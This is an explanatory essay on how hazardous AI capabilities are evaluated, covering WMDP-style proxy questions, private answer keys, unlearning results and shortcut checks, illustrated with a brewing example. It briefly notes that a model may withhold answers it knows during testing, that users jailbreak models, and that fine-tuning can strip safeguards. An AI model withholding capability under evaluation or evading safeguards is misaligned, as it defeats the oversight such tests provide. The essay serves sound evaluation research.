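# Measuring hazardous AI capability through benign proxy questions and private answer keys

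## What an inspector has to find out without seeing the hazard

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Evaluators usually run these tests before the developer releases the model. AI companies test their own models, and governments and outside organisations have also built tests. In most of them, an evaluator puts questions to the model, marks its responses against an answer key (reference answers or marking criteria) and reports a score.

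A test of weapons-making knowledge becomes a manual when the correct answers are attached. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) makes this point about benchmarks, the standardised question sets that researchers publish so that anyone can score a model. Benchmarks normally include the answers in readable form, and *Hashmarks* argues that doing this for bioterrorism would create a public "FAQ" on the subject. Keeping the test secret would avoid this, but the official who must act on the score would then have to trust a test they can't read, in a subject they don't know.

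### Why the questions are a hazard too

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The plainest case is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom also described idea hazards, where the general idea is all that a well-prepared reader needs, and attention hazards, where pointing at material that is already public raises the risk. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm and doesn't know which would work, so pointing to one shortens the search. Deleting a test's answer key therefore doesn't make the test safe, because the questions still show which steps the experts thought worth asking about. For similar reasons, the biologist Kevin Esvelt deliberately left the citations out of one paragraph of *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*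 (2018), because each link to a public hazard makes the details a little easier for everyone to find.

A list of forbidden facts wouldn't be enough either. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that no clear line separates safe biology from dangerous biology. They proposed judging information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available, and rated the hardest missing piece of a puzzle as the most hazardous.

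Secrecy can make mistakes harder to catch. In 2013 two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and the researchers, with the journal's agreement, withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from bad actors, but also from most of the people who could have checked the claim or worked on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original papers on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. A private test of an AI model carries a similar risk, because few people are in a position to notice if its questions are bad.

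### Knowing, saying and helping

A model has a hazardous capability if it can give help that would materially advance the making or use of a weapon, or a serious cyberattack. A single score tends to blur the different parts of that capability. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) separates what the model knows, whether it keeps refusing when a user persists, and how usable its output is once it complies. It scored twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and found that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they kept refusing under pressure. The correlations between the measures ran from about 0.33 to 0.56, but with only twelve models, these are hard to distinguish from zero or from much stronger correlations. The case for keeping the measures separate therefore rests more on reasoning than on these results. Knowledge alone overstates the risk because a model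 may know and still refuse, while refusals alone understate it because the few answers that get through may be usable.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet, so nobody can measure it from the model's answers alone.

A harmless subject helps to distinguish these. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses culturing yeast as an example of knowledge that a safe model should keep. Suppose yeast were the dangerous subject, and an inspector who has never brewed had to find out whether a model can rescue a failed fermentation.

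Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and brewers track its progress by measuring the density of the liquid, which falls as the sugar is used up. In this example, which uses invented figures, a beginner's beer started at 1.060 and should finish near 1.012, but it has read 1.030 for four days. The yeast may have gone dormant in a cold garage, or the beginner may have steeped the grain too hot, which leaves sugars that the yeast can't digest. The beer may also be finished and the reading wrong. A refractometer, a small optical gauge, reads too high once the sample contains alcohol, and for a beer of this strength it shows roughly 1.030 when the true figure is 1.012. An experienced brewer asks which instrument the beginner used before suggesting anything.

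One model's answer is to add sugar so that the yeast has something to eat. That sounds fine to someone who has never brewed, but it won't fix any of the three problems. Another model's reply is a question about the refractometer, which is better, but the inspector has no way to see that. A third model's refusal to discuss alcohol leaves open whether it has any relevant knowledge. A model might also give a complete, correct answer that is already on every homebrewing forum, in which case the capability is real but the uplift is close to zero.

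### Who sees what

Such a test involves six jobs, though one organisation often does several of them. The question writer, here the experienced brewer, has to understand the hazard and sees all of it. The key holder keeps the reference answers and normally sees them alongside the questions, although Bricman designed a scheme in which the auditor who publishes the test holds the answers only in scrambled form. The operator runs the model and is usually the developer, since the model sits on the developer's computers. An operator can record every question and every answer the model gives without holding the key. The grader compares the model's answers with the key and so sees everything. The inspector, who must state whether the model has the capability, should be able to work from scores, an account of the method and a human baseline, meaning the score that people of stated expertise reach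 on the same questions. The reader of the finding, perhaps a minister or a company's board, gets a sentence or two.

A better test exposes the operator and the grader to more of the hazard. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explained that to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, evaluators need a version without safeguards, one that its developer has not trained to refuse. If that version has the capability, it writes out the hazardous answer, and the transcript then amounts to a second answer key, however well the key holder guards the first. Multiple-choice questions help because the model only has to return a letter, but a model that reasons in writing before it answers may still write out the hazardous details.

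Bucknall and his co-authors express the resulting conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. A privacy problem exists if $P_M \cap R_E$ is non-empty, for instance when the evaluator needs the unguarded version of the model and the owner won't hand it over. The problem is mutual if $P_E \cap R_M$ is also non-empty, for instance when the owner insists on seeing the questions first. Evaluators have reason to refuse, because the questions may themselves be sensitive and may end up in the next model's training data once the owner has them.

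Technology can block some of these views. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the software group OpenMined ran a model and a biology question set inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't read. The partners used public stand-ins for both, including GPT-2, a small and by then very old model, so the trial tested the arrangement without putting any real secret at risk.

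### Three designs

A proxy question is safe enough to show, and its answer correlates with hazardous knowledge that the question doesn't reveal. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, from 3,668 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote to be close to the dangerous material without containing it. For brewing, a proxy question might ask how steeping temperature changes the sugars in the liquid, without mentioning a stalled batch. Anyone, including the inspector, can run a test like this and read every question. But software that gathers training text from the web can also collect the questions, which can lead to contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model scores well because it has seen them.

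Experts can instead write the questions they want answered and withhold the whole set from the public and, where possible, from the developer. In practice, tests often combine secrecy with substitution. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes three kinds of test that the company ran on a code-writing model anyone can download: public biology tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of work that applies directly to harmful agents. Even in the third kind, outside experts had replaced the harmful agents with "proxy agents", organisms with similar properties but less potential for harm. An inspector would want to know whom a test is hidden from, because Meta helped to develop these proxy tests and ran them on its own model, which means they were hidden from the public but not from the developer.

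The beginner's beer is an example of the remaining design, the troubleshooting task, which describes a procedure that went wrong and asks what to change. These questions test know-how that people mostly pick up by doing the work. In the full form of this design, the model replies in its own words, an outside specialist marks the reply, and the inspector receives the mark. Because specialists' time is expensive and they have to read every reply, test builders often compromise. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting in virology, but Meta ran it in a multiple-choice format that a program can mark.

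| Role | Public proxy questions | Private expert-written test | Externally graded troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writer | The hazard, which stays out of the questions | Everything | Everything |
| Key holder | A key that is public anyway | Questions and key | Tasks and marking criteria |
| Operator | Questions, model's answers and key, all safe to show | Questions and model's answers, unless technology hides them | Tasks and model's full written advice, unless technology hides them |
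| Grader | Usually a program, comparing letters | A program or a cleared person | An outside specialist, who reads everything |
| Inspector | Anything they care to read | Score, baseline, account of method | Marks, baseline, account of method |
| Reader of the finding | Conclusion, and the test itself if curious | Conclusion | Conclusion |

### The inspector who is not an expert

The inspector may be a regulatory official with legal powers but no laboratory training, or an auditor who knows how to check procedures in any field. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagined inspectors from other countries watching a developer's staff carry out the evaluation. Such inspectors could check that nobody swapped the model or skipped a question, even if they understood none of the answers. But Scher and Thiergart expected it to be hard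 to give them enough access to be sure which model was being tested without creating a security risk.

The inspector may also be an AI system. Scher and Thiergart suggested that rival states could jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would work on sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. That arrangement is safe only if the bot keeps the data secret, and they noted that it would need better resistance to jailbreaks, the prompts with which users get a model to ignore its restrictions. The builders of a knowledge-restricted inspector instead remove the hazardous knowledge or withhold it in training, so that no prompt can extract it later. But an AI inspector that reads a transcript to judge it can repeat the contents while it works, so its builders also have to restrict what it reads. Such an inspector may well find bad advice persuasive because it lacks the relevant knowledge,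 as a person who has never brewed might with the advice about adding sugar.

### Present or absent

An inspector may need to certify either that a model has a capability or that it lacks it. A test that gives good evidence for one of these claims gives poor evidence for the other, and the test's design determines which claim it supports better.

Li and colleagues held that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a high score doesn't make a model unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon takes. This treats proxy knowledge as an ingredient. A model that has no idea what yeast does is unlikely to rescue the beer, and a model that knows all about yeast may still miss the refractometer. A failed proxy test therefore counts towards absence and a passed one counts only weakly towards presence. (The argument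 is looser than it looks, because correlation isn't necessity. Someone can memorise a rescue recipe without understanding any of it.)

With troubleshooting tasks, by contrast, success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model diagnoses several stuck batches to the satisfaction of a brewer who has made sure the cases weren't in its training data, it has the capability being tested. If it fails, it may only have needed a different prompt. Even taken at face value, failures limit the estimate of the model's capability only loosely. If a model solves none of $n$ randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper limit on the share it could solve is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For thirty brewing problems (again an invented number), that is about 9.5%.

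Both ways of showing that a capability is absent depend on the model doing its best. Getting it to do so is called elicitation, and an inspector who sees only a score can't tell a model that lacks an answer from one that withholds it. Meta gave the models long output limits, tried various system prompts and reported the best results. It also counted refusals, which were 1.7% or lower on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP and 3 to 4% for one comparison model on Meta's private tests. So few refusals can't have lowered the scores much, but the counts include only open refusals, and Bricman conceded that his protocol can't ensure that the tested model answers honestly. Scher and Thiergart thought that proving sufficient elicitation may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, in which a user retrains the downloaded model to strip its safeguards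 or add skills, because it assumed that the likely attacker isn't an expert in developing language models.

Meta concluded that releasing its model would add little risk to what already exists, not that the model lacked the capability. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, the model scored 23.8%, against 22.0% for human experts, so the result wouldn't support certifying that it can't troubleshoot virology. Meta based its conclusion on three other downloadable models that scored higher on the same questions, one of them 40.7%. Lewis and colleagues proposed the same standard for information in general, counting only the harm it adds beyond what is widely available. An inspector can apply this standard without knowing any virology, provided all the scores come from the same test, but it shows only that the model is no worse than models people can already download.

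## Writing questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

A proxy question has to be close enough to the dangerous material to predict whether a model knows it, but far enough away to be safe to publish. Two intended uses affected how Li and colleagues struck that balance in WMDP. They wanted a public measurement, because AI companies' private tests covered only a few specific routes to a weapon and were closed to outside researchers. They also wanted to study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, and needed a way to check that the knowledge was gone. With unlearning in mind, they wrote mainly about offensive knowledge, because a developer using the benchmark to decide what to remove might otherwise remove knowledge of biosafety procedures too.

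### Starting from the attack

The question writers were academics and technical consultants in each field. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where an AI model might help. They then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what an attacker might need to know to carry out those steps.

| Field | Steps in the threat model | Questions | Share of total |
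|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Choosing an agent; a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning; release | 1,273 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity | Reconnaissance; finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it; using the tool; keeping control afterwards | 1,987 | 54% |
| Chemistry | Obtaining materials; making the compound; purifying and checking it; transporting it; deploying it | 408 | 11% |

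The three scores are more useful apart, which is how Li and colleagues report them, because an average over all 3,668 questions would mostly reflect knowledge of hacking. The questions are also spread unevenly within each field. About 1,240 of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and building exploits, and only 20 concern reconnaissance. The writers chose this emphasis because building an exploit is often the hardest stage, and much less skilled people can use one once it has been packaged. In chemistry, 127 of the 408 questions test general knowledge of the materials, while 19 cover purification and 15 cover avoiding detection. In a category of 15 questions, one answer changes the score by nearly 7 percentage points, so a chemistry score can't show which step of the threat model an AI could help with.

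A detailed threat model helps question writers find the steps that matter, but it would also help an attacker find them. Li and colleagues accepted that they couldn't publicly list every relevant area of biology. In consultation with outside biosecurity experts, they chose areas that they thought would show what kind of information is harmful without adding much risk. For the release step, they relied on historical cases and deliberately added nothing about pandemic agents. A model's score could therefore leave out much of its knowledge of that step.

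Knowledge also may not be the right thing to test, since an attacker's main difficulty may be getting equipment and materials. Li and colleagues replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't establish how much of the risk depends on it, and a multiple-choice test can't either.

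### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell's energy. Red is knowledge of how to carry out an attack. Yellow lies between and includes expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. All the WMDP questions are meant to be yellow, on the theory that a model without yellow knowledge won't have red knowledge either.

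The writers looked for yellow questions among the precursors, neighbours and components of a hazard. A precursor is something that people learn or develop on the way to the hazard. A neighbour belongs to the same topic but is less dangerous. A chemistry topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to very hazardous, so the writers collected questions near the boundary. A component is one part of the hazard. Malicious software needs parts that do the damage, set it off and spread the software, and a question can cover one of these without the others. Defenders need to understand many of the same parts, so the writers chose components with mainly offensive uses.

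The beginner's stalled beer can show how these differ. Suppose that the right response were too dangerous to print: correct the refractometer reading for alcohol, and find that the beer has finished. A question writer could approach it in these ways:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Why does the liquid become less dense as it ferments? | Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, which is lighter than water |
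| Neighbour | A floating density gauge is made for use at 20°C. Does it read too high or too low in a sample at 35°C? | Too low, because warm liquid is less dense |
| Component | A refractometer estimates sugar from how strongly a liquid bends light. Does alcohol bend light more or less than water? | More |

The precursor is in every brewing book, so printing it reveals nothing, but nearly every model will get it right. The neighbour tests whether a model knows that gauges can mislead brewers, but it uses a different gauge and error. The component is the fact the rescue depends on. It's harmless as optics, but a reader who finds it in a test about stalled beer can guess that the refractometer is the problem.

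A hypothetical example shows how much the extra exposure improves the test. Suppose 40 of 100 models can rescue the beer. If 39 of those 40 and 54 of the other 60 pass the precursor question, 42% of the models that pass can do the rescue, barely more than the 40% an inspector would assume without a test. If 36 of the 40 and 30 of the 60 pass the neighbour question, the figure is 55%. If 38 and 12 pass the component question, it is 76%.

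Being nearer doesn't guarantee this, however. If models could answer the component question from school physics without knowing anything about beer, many more than 12 of the other 60 would pass. A component predicts well only if few people learn it for other reasons, and publishing such a component also reveals the most.

Some researchers think WMDP's questions are too far removed from the hazard. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall "rather than actionable scenarios". Its own questions span twelve disciplines and link hazardous substances and organisms to every stage of misuse. In the brewing example, that means asking about the stalled beer itself. The criticism of recall is fair, but scenario questions lose much of the safety that proxy questions were supposed to provide.

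The answer format involves a similar choice. In WMDP the model doesn't write anything. A program reads the probability that the model gives to each of the four letters and takes the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \log p(k \mid \text{question and options})$$

Scoring this way is safe, but it tests only whether the model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one. It also costs little to run and is easy to repeat, which is probably part of why developers still use the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports accuracies from 58.6% to 78.2% for several models scored this way on a fixed copy of the chemistry questions, where guessing would give 25%.

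### Review and removal

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. In a separate safety review, Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question that seemed sensitive by their own judgement of the risks, and immediately dropped those questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export controls, which restrict the transfer of weapons-related technical information as well as goods. That review addresses whether publication is legal, but legal publication could still cause harm.

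The benchmark cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question. For each biology question, that had to cover a writer, two quality checkers and two safety reviewers. None of them can have spent long on it unless many worked unpaid or the true cost was much higher.

Dropping a question as soon as one specialist objects is cautious, but the questions specialists object to are likely to be the ones most closely related to the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information. If no other biology questions were removed, that was about 9% of the 1,395 candidates, and it probably included some of the best predictors of hazardous capability. Adding more reviewers would make the published set safer, but more people would have read the dangerous candidates.

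Reviewing questions one at a time can also miss what several hundred of them, each harmless alone, reveal together. Biosecurity experts' early advice on which areas to include offers some protection, since it covered areas rather than individual questions.

### The test on 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions they had removed to test their proxy. They kept these questions private and compared Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. Zephyr-7B is a small model that anyone can download.

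Their unlearning method retrains a model on two collections of text. For biology, the first collection consisted of research papers that the writers had used to produce WMDP questions. On this text, training pushes the model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) towards a large random vector, so that later layers can't make sense of them. The second collection was ordinary text from Wikipedia, on which training keeps the activations close to their original values. If $h$ is the original model's activation at a given word and $h'$ is the retrained model's, the method minimises

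$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h' - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the random vector, $c$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects the ordinary text.

Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. Li and colleagues plotted the private scores beside the public ones, described the two as similar before and after the drop, and concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

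"Similar" is a loose description when one of the sets has only 122 questions. If those questions are a random sample of the sensitive ones that experts could have written, and the model gets 60% of them right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{122}} \approx 0.044$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 percentage points either way. The public set is ten times larger and adds little to the uncertainty. A private score anywhere from about 55% to 73% would therefore have been statistically indistinguishable from the public 63.7%.

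For the public questions to work as a proxy, scores on them need to rise and fall with scores on the private questions from model to model, but the averages don't have to be similar. If every model scored 15 points lower on the private questions, the public score would still predict the private one perfectly. Measuring one model twice can't show whether the scores move together, because any two points lie on a straight line. The second point is also weak evidence because a model that is close to guessing will get similar scores on almost any pair of four-option tests.

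Strong models tend to do better on every test, so two scores can rise together even if the tests have nothing else in common. Unlearning avoids most of this problem because it changes one area of knowledge in a single model. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, so a loss of general ability can't explain why it did so much worse on the private questions.

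Ordinary knowledge of virology might explain why accuracy fell on both the public and private questions, though. Zephyr-7B's accuracy also fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and were not written to stand in for weapons knowledge. If falling along with the private set were enough to make a question set a proxy, an introductory virology exam would qualify, and Li and colleagues would not have needed to spend $200,000 on questions closer to the hazard. The evidence is weaker still because the unlearning method trained on papers behind the public questions, and the private questions, which came from the same writing process, probably drew on many of the same papers.

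The result supports the claim that when this method removed the public knowledge from one model, it also removed the more sensitive knowledge. That is useful to someone who wants to know whether unlearning works. Li and colleagues also wrote that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but 122 multiple-choice questions are limited evidence for that broader claim.

### What a stronger test would need

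The most obvious improvement is to test more models. Li and colleagues' full results cover ten versions of four models, counting the unlearned ones. Nine were versions of models that anyone can download, so the researchers could have run them on the private set without sending a sensitive question to another company. Some would have been especially informative because other unlearning methods left them partway between the extremes, with public biology scores of 43.8%, 50.2% and 59.5%.

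Adding questions is more dangerous than adding models because it creates more sensitive material to protect. At 60% accuracy, a test builder would need about 1,000 private questions, eight times the existing 122, to reduce the margin of error from 9 points to 3. Running another downloadable model on the existing set creates no new sensitive questions.

With many models, however, general ability becomes a problem again. For the four models in the paper before any unlearning, the correlation between WMDP biology scores and overall MMLU scores is about 0.97. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a correlation close to that would mean that the biology questions mostly measure general ability. The private questions would probably do the same, and the two sets would then correlate even if neither had anything to do with weapons.

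The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two scores move together once the effect of a third has been taken out. If $x$ is the public score, $y$ the private score and $g$ a measure of general ability,

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the public and private scores correlate at 0.90 across thirty models, and that their correlations with general ability are 0.95 and 0.93. Controlling for general ability, the partial correlation is about 0.14, with a 95% range of roughly −0.24 to 0.48. The 0.90 would therefore be almost no evidence that the public questions track hazardous knowledge in particular. Given the virology result above, a careful test would also control for ordinary knowledge of the subject, because only that can show whether writing questions near the hazard achieved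 anything.

Thirty models may also provide fewer than thirty independent pieces of evidence, because many are retrained versions of one another or learned from much the same text. For example, two of the four models in the paper are Zephyr-7B and Mixtral. Zephyr-7B is a retrained version of Mistral-7B, which comes from the same company as Mixtral.

The questions also have to separate the models, because a question that every model gets right adds nothing to a correlation. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it divides stronger from weaker test-takers. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied it to several sets of biology questions and found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about current models. A group of difficult tasks still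 did, and recent improvement was concentrated in those, which are also the tasks that theory links to real-world risk. If that's right, a test of the proxy should focus mainly on hard questions, which are also likely to be the more sensitive ones.

None of this would show how close to the hazard a question needs to be, but a matched design could. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 biology prompts for *RefusalBench*, in 47 groups of three. Each group keeps the framing of the task the same and changes only the level of biological risk. They used the prompts to study when models refuse, but the same design could measure how much a question's closeness to the hazard improves its predictions. A test builder would write each question at several distances from the hazard, withhold the nearest version and test how well each of the others predicts results on it across many models. The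 best version to publish would be the most distant one that still predicts well. At present, test builders choose that distance by expert judgement.

### DualChem

In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, announced DualChem, a newer benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, whose staff also helped create WMDP, developed it with the US government's centre for evaluating AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chemistry experts wrote the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Government specialists advised on the scope and the categories, which include molecular design, synthesis and purification. The government also chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

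WMDP's writers made their questions safe by asking about knowledge further from the hazard. DualChem's writers looked for questions that a legitimate chemist and a weapons maker might both ask. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could lead to something good or bad. Scale also keeps the questions private. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models adapt to tests that circulate widely, and that holding the data back made the results trustworthy. Secrecy also lets the writers ask for more detail than they could publish, although an outsider can't tell how much more, if any, they asked for.

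Sehwag reported an average score of about 50% across more than 30 models and a top score of about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the top score is about 4 points. The scores are hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't describe the answer format, and 50% shows much less ability on a four-option test than on one where the model has to write out a procedure.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and about 48% with help from a model, roughly what the average model scored by itself. Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to find out how much a novice could gain, but people with chemistry degrees aren't novices. The announcement also doesn't state whether the participants working alone could search the internet. If they couldn't, a search engine might have provided some of the 16-point gain, and the uplift from the model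 would be smaller.

Models often recognised that a question was potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer, and their ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag told FedScoop that she would have expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but the researchers found no such pattern. This is a weakness in the models' judgement. The high rate of answering is harder to criticise, because the writers chose questions with legitimate uses, and a model that refused to explain protein synthesis would be useless to most people who asked.

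The same ambiguity makes it unclear what a high score implies about weapons. A model that scores 67% is good at difficult laboratory chemistry, some of which a weapons maker would also need. Before treating the score as a measure of hazardous capability, an inspector would want evidence that it predicts performance on plainly hazardous questions. Li and colleagues tried to show this for biology, but Sehwag's announcement reports no such comparison. An easier first step would be to test the same 30 or so models on the public WMDP chemistry questions and see whether the two scores still correlate after controlling for general ability. A strong correlation would not show that either test measures knowledge of weapons, but a weak one would mean that at least one of them measures it poorly.

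## Checking that the questions test knowledge and not exam technique

A proxy question can be suitably close to the hazard and still be a poor measure of what a model knows. A model may pick the correct option because it is the longest, or because the question was in its training data. It may also know the answer but be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. Test builders can check for these problems in the following order.

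| Check | How the failure shows itself | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the options give the answer away? | Models score well above 25% without seeing the question | Anyone with the questions, the key and a few models |
| Is the key right? | Strong models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong | Anyone can list the suspects, but an expert has to decide |
| Has the model seen the test? | Accuracy falls when testers reorder the options, reword the question or ask new questions of the same difficulty | Anyone can reorder options; an expert should check new wording |
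| Is the test too easy? | Strong models bunch together near the top | Anyone with scores from several models |

The check on the answer options comes first because it takes only computer time and saves experts from examining questions that the builder will drop anyway. The contamination check comes after the check on the answer key because testers have to repeat it with every new model. The check for saturation, where the best models score too high for the test to separate them, comes last because guessable or leaked questions could also produce scores near the top.

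### Answers that the options give away

Suppose a brewing test asks why a refractometer reads too high at the end of fermentation. The options are that the lens is dirty, that the sample is cold, that the beer is dark, and that alcohol bends light more than water does, so brewers have to correct the reading. Someone who has never brewed could get this right without reading the question, because only one option is long and detailed. Question writers easily make this mistake because correct answers often need qualifications to be strictly true.

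Testers look for such cues by showing a model only the answer options and counting how often it picks the right one. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found that in 11 of 12 cases, language models did significantly better this way than by always choosing the most common answer. Larger models tended to do better, so a test that passes this check may fail it with a stronger model.

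In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the check on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout scored 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B scored 50.12%. All three chose the correct answer to 405 questions (31.81%), which the researchers classed as shortcut questions. They kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

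If three models had guessed blindly, all three would have been right on the same question only about 20 times. With the accuracies they actually achieved, but independent choices, this would have happened only about 179 times, so the models were probably using many of the same cues. By subtraction, they got between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions right from the options alone, which is close to guessing. Some of that fall in accuracy is automatic, because the researchers used these same models' answers to choose which questions to remove. A different model might find more cues in the robust subset.

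The researchers also tried taking the options out of the prompt. In this version the model sees only the question, and a program calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers. It averages over the length of the answer so that long ones don't lose out:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is one of the answers, and $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token (a word or part of one). Guessing still scores about 25%, but the model can't compare the options because it is never shown them together. The format doesn't suit questions that refer to their own options, such as those with "all of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

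| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

Each model scores 8 to 10 points lower on the robust questions than on the full set, but their order stays the same. An inspector who only wanted to rank these models could therefore have used the full set without much harm. But removing the answer options changes the order. Gemma-3 4B beats the researchers' own model by 8 points on the full set and has no lead without the options, so its advantage may have come from being better at comparing them. However, without options, a model can lose the mark if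 it would word the correct answer differently.

Practice with the format seems to matter much less. When O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, scores on the robust questions rose by only about 2 points.

A model can pick the right option without seeing the question because it knows the subject. An experienced brewer who saw only the four refractometer options would recognise them as possible reasons for a bad reading, work out roughly what the question was, and answer it from knowledge. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore also asked models to reconstruct the missing question, and counted a shortcut only when they chose the right option and the reconstructed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts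 from 83% to 6%.

*BenchMarker* didn't cover WMDP, but O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that WMDP's shortcut questions also measure some knowledge. The researchers trained versions of their model on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. These versions can serve as control models, meaning models already known to have or lack the knowledge being tested. Accuracy should have stayed about the same if the shortcut questions tested only exam technique, but it fell from 73% in the ordinary model to 49% in one filtered version and 57% in another. The drop was smaller on the robust questions, from 43% to about 34%. A builder who deletes every shortcut question therefore probably discards useful ones. But the filtered models still answered about half of the shortcut questions correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing, and it's hard to attribute much of that to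 knowledge.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that a different AI model had rewritten to be false. This often raised the models' scores on the biology tests, which also suggests exam technique, since false papers shouldn't teach correct facts. The researchers suspected that the biological language had made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

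Question writers can avoid some cues to the correct answer, but they can easily introduce new ones. When O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 further questions, they told it to try not to make the correct answer the longest. If the model always followed this instruction, a test-taker who noticed the pattern could rule out the longest option and guess among the other three, which would raise the expected score from 25% to 33%.

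### Correcting for guessing

There is a standard formula for removing lucky guesses from a score. Suppose a model knows a share $t$ of the answers and picks at random among $k$ options on the rest. Its expected score is $p = t + (1-t)/k$, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

On a four-option test, a score of 25% becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 100%.

The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses blindly, and shortcuts break that assumption. In an invented example, 20% of the questions have a shortcut that the model always finds, and the model knows 30% of the answers to the others. Its expected score is

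$$0.20 + 0.80 \times (0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.25) = 0.58$$

which the formula corrects to $(0.58 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.44$. It has removed the blind guesses but counted every shortcut as knowledge, so the result is 14 points too high.

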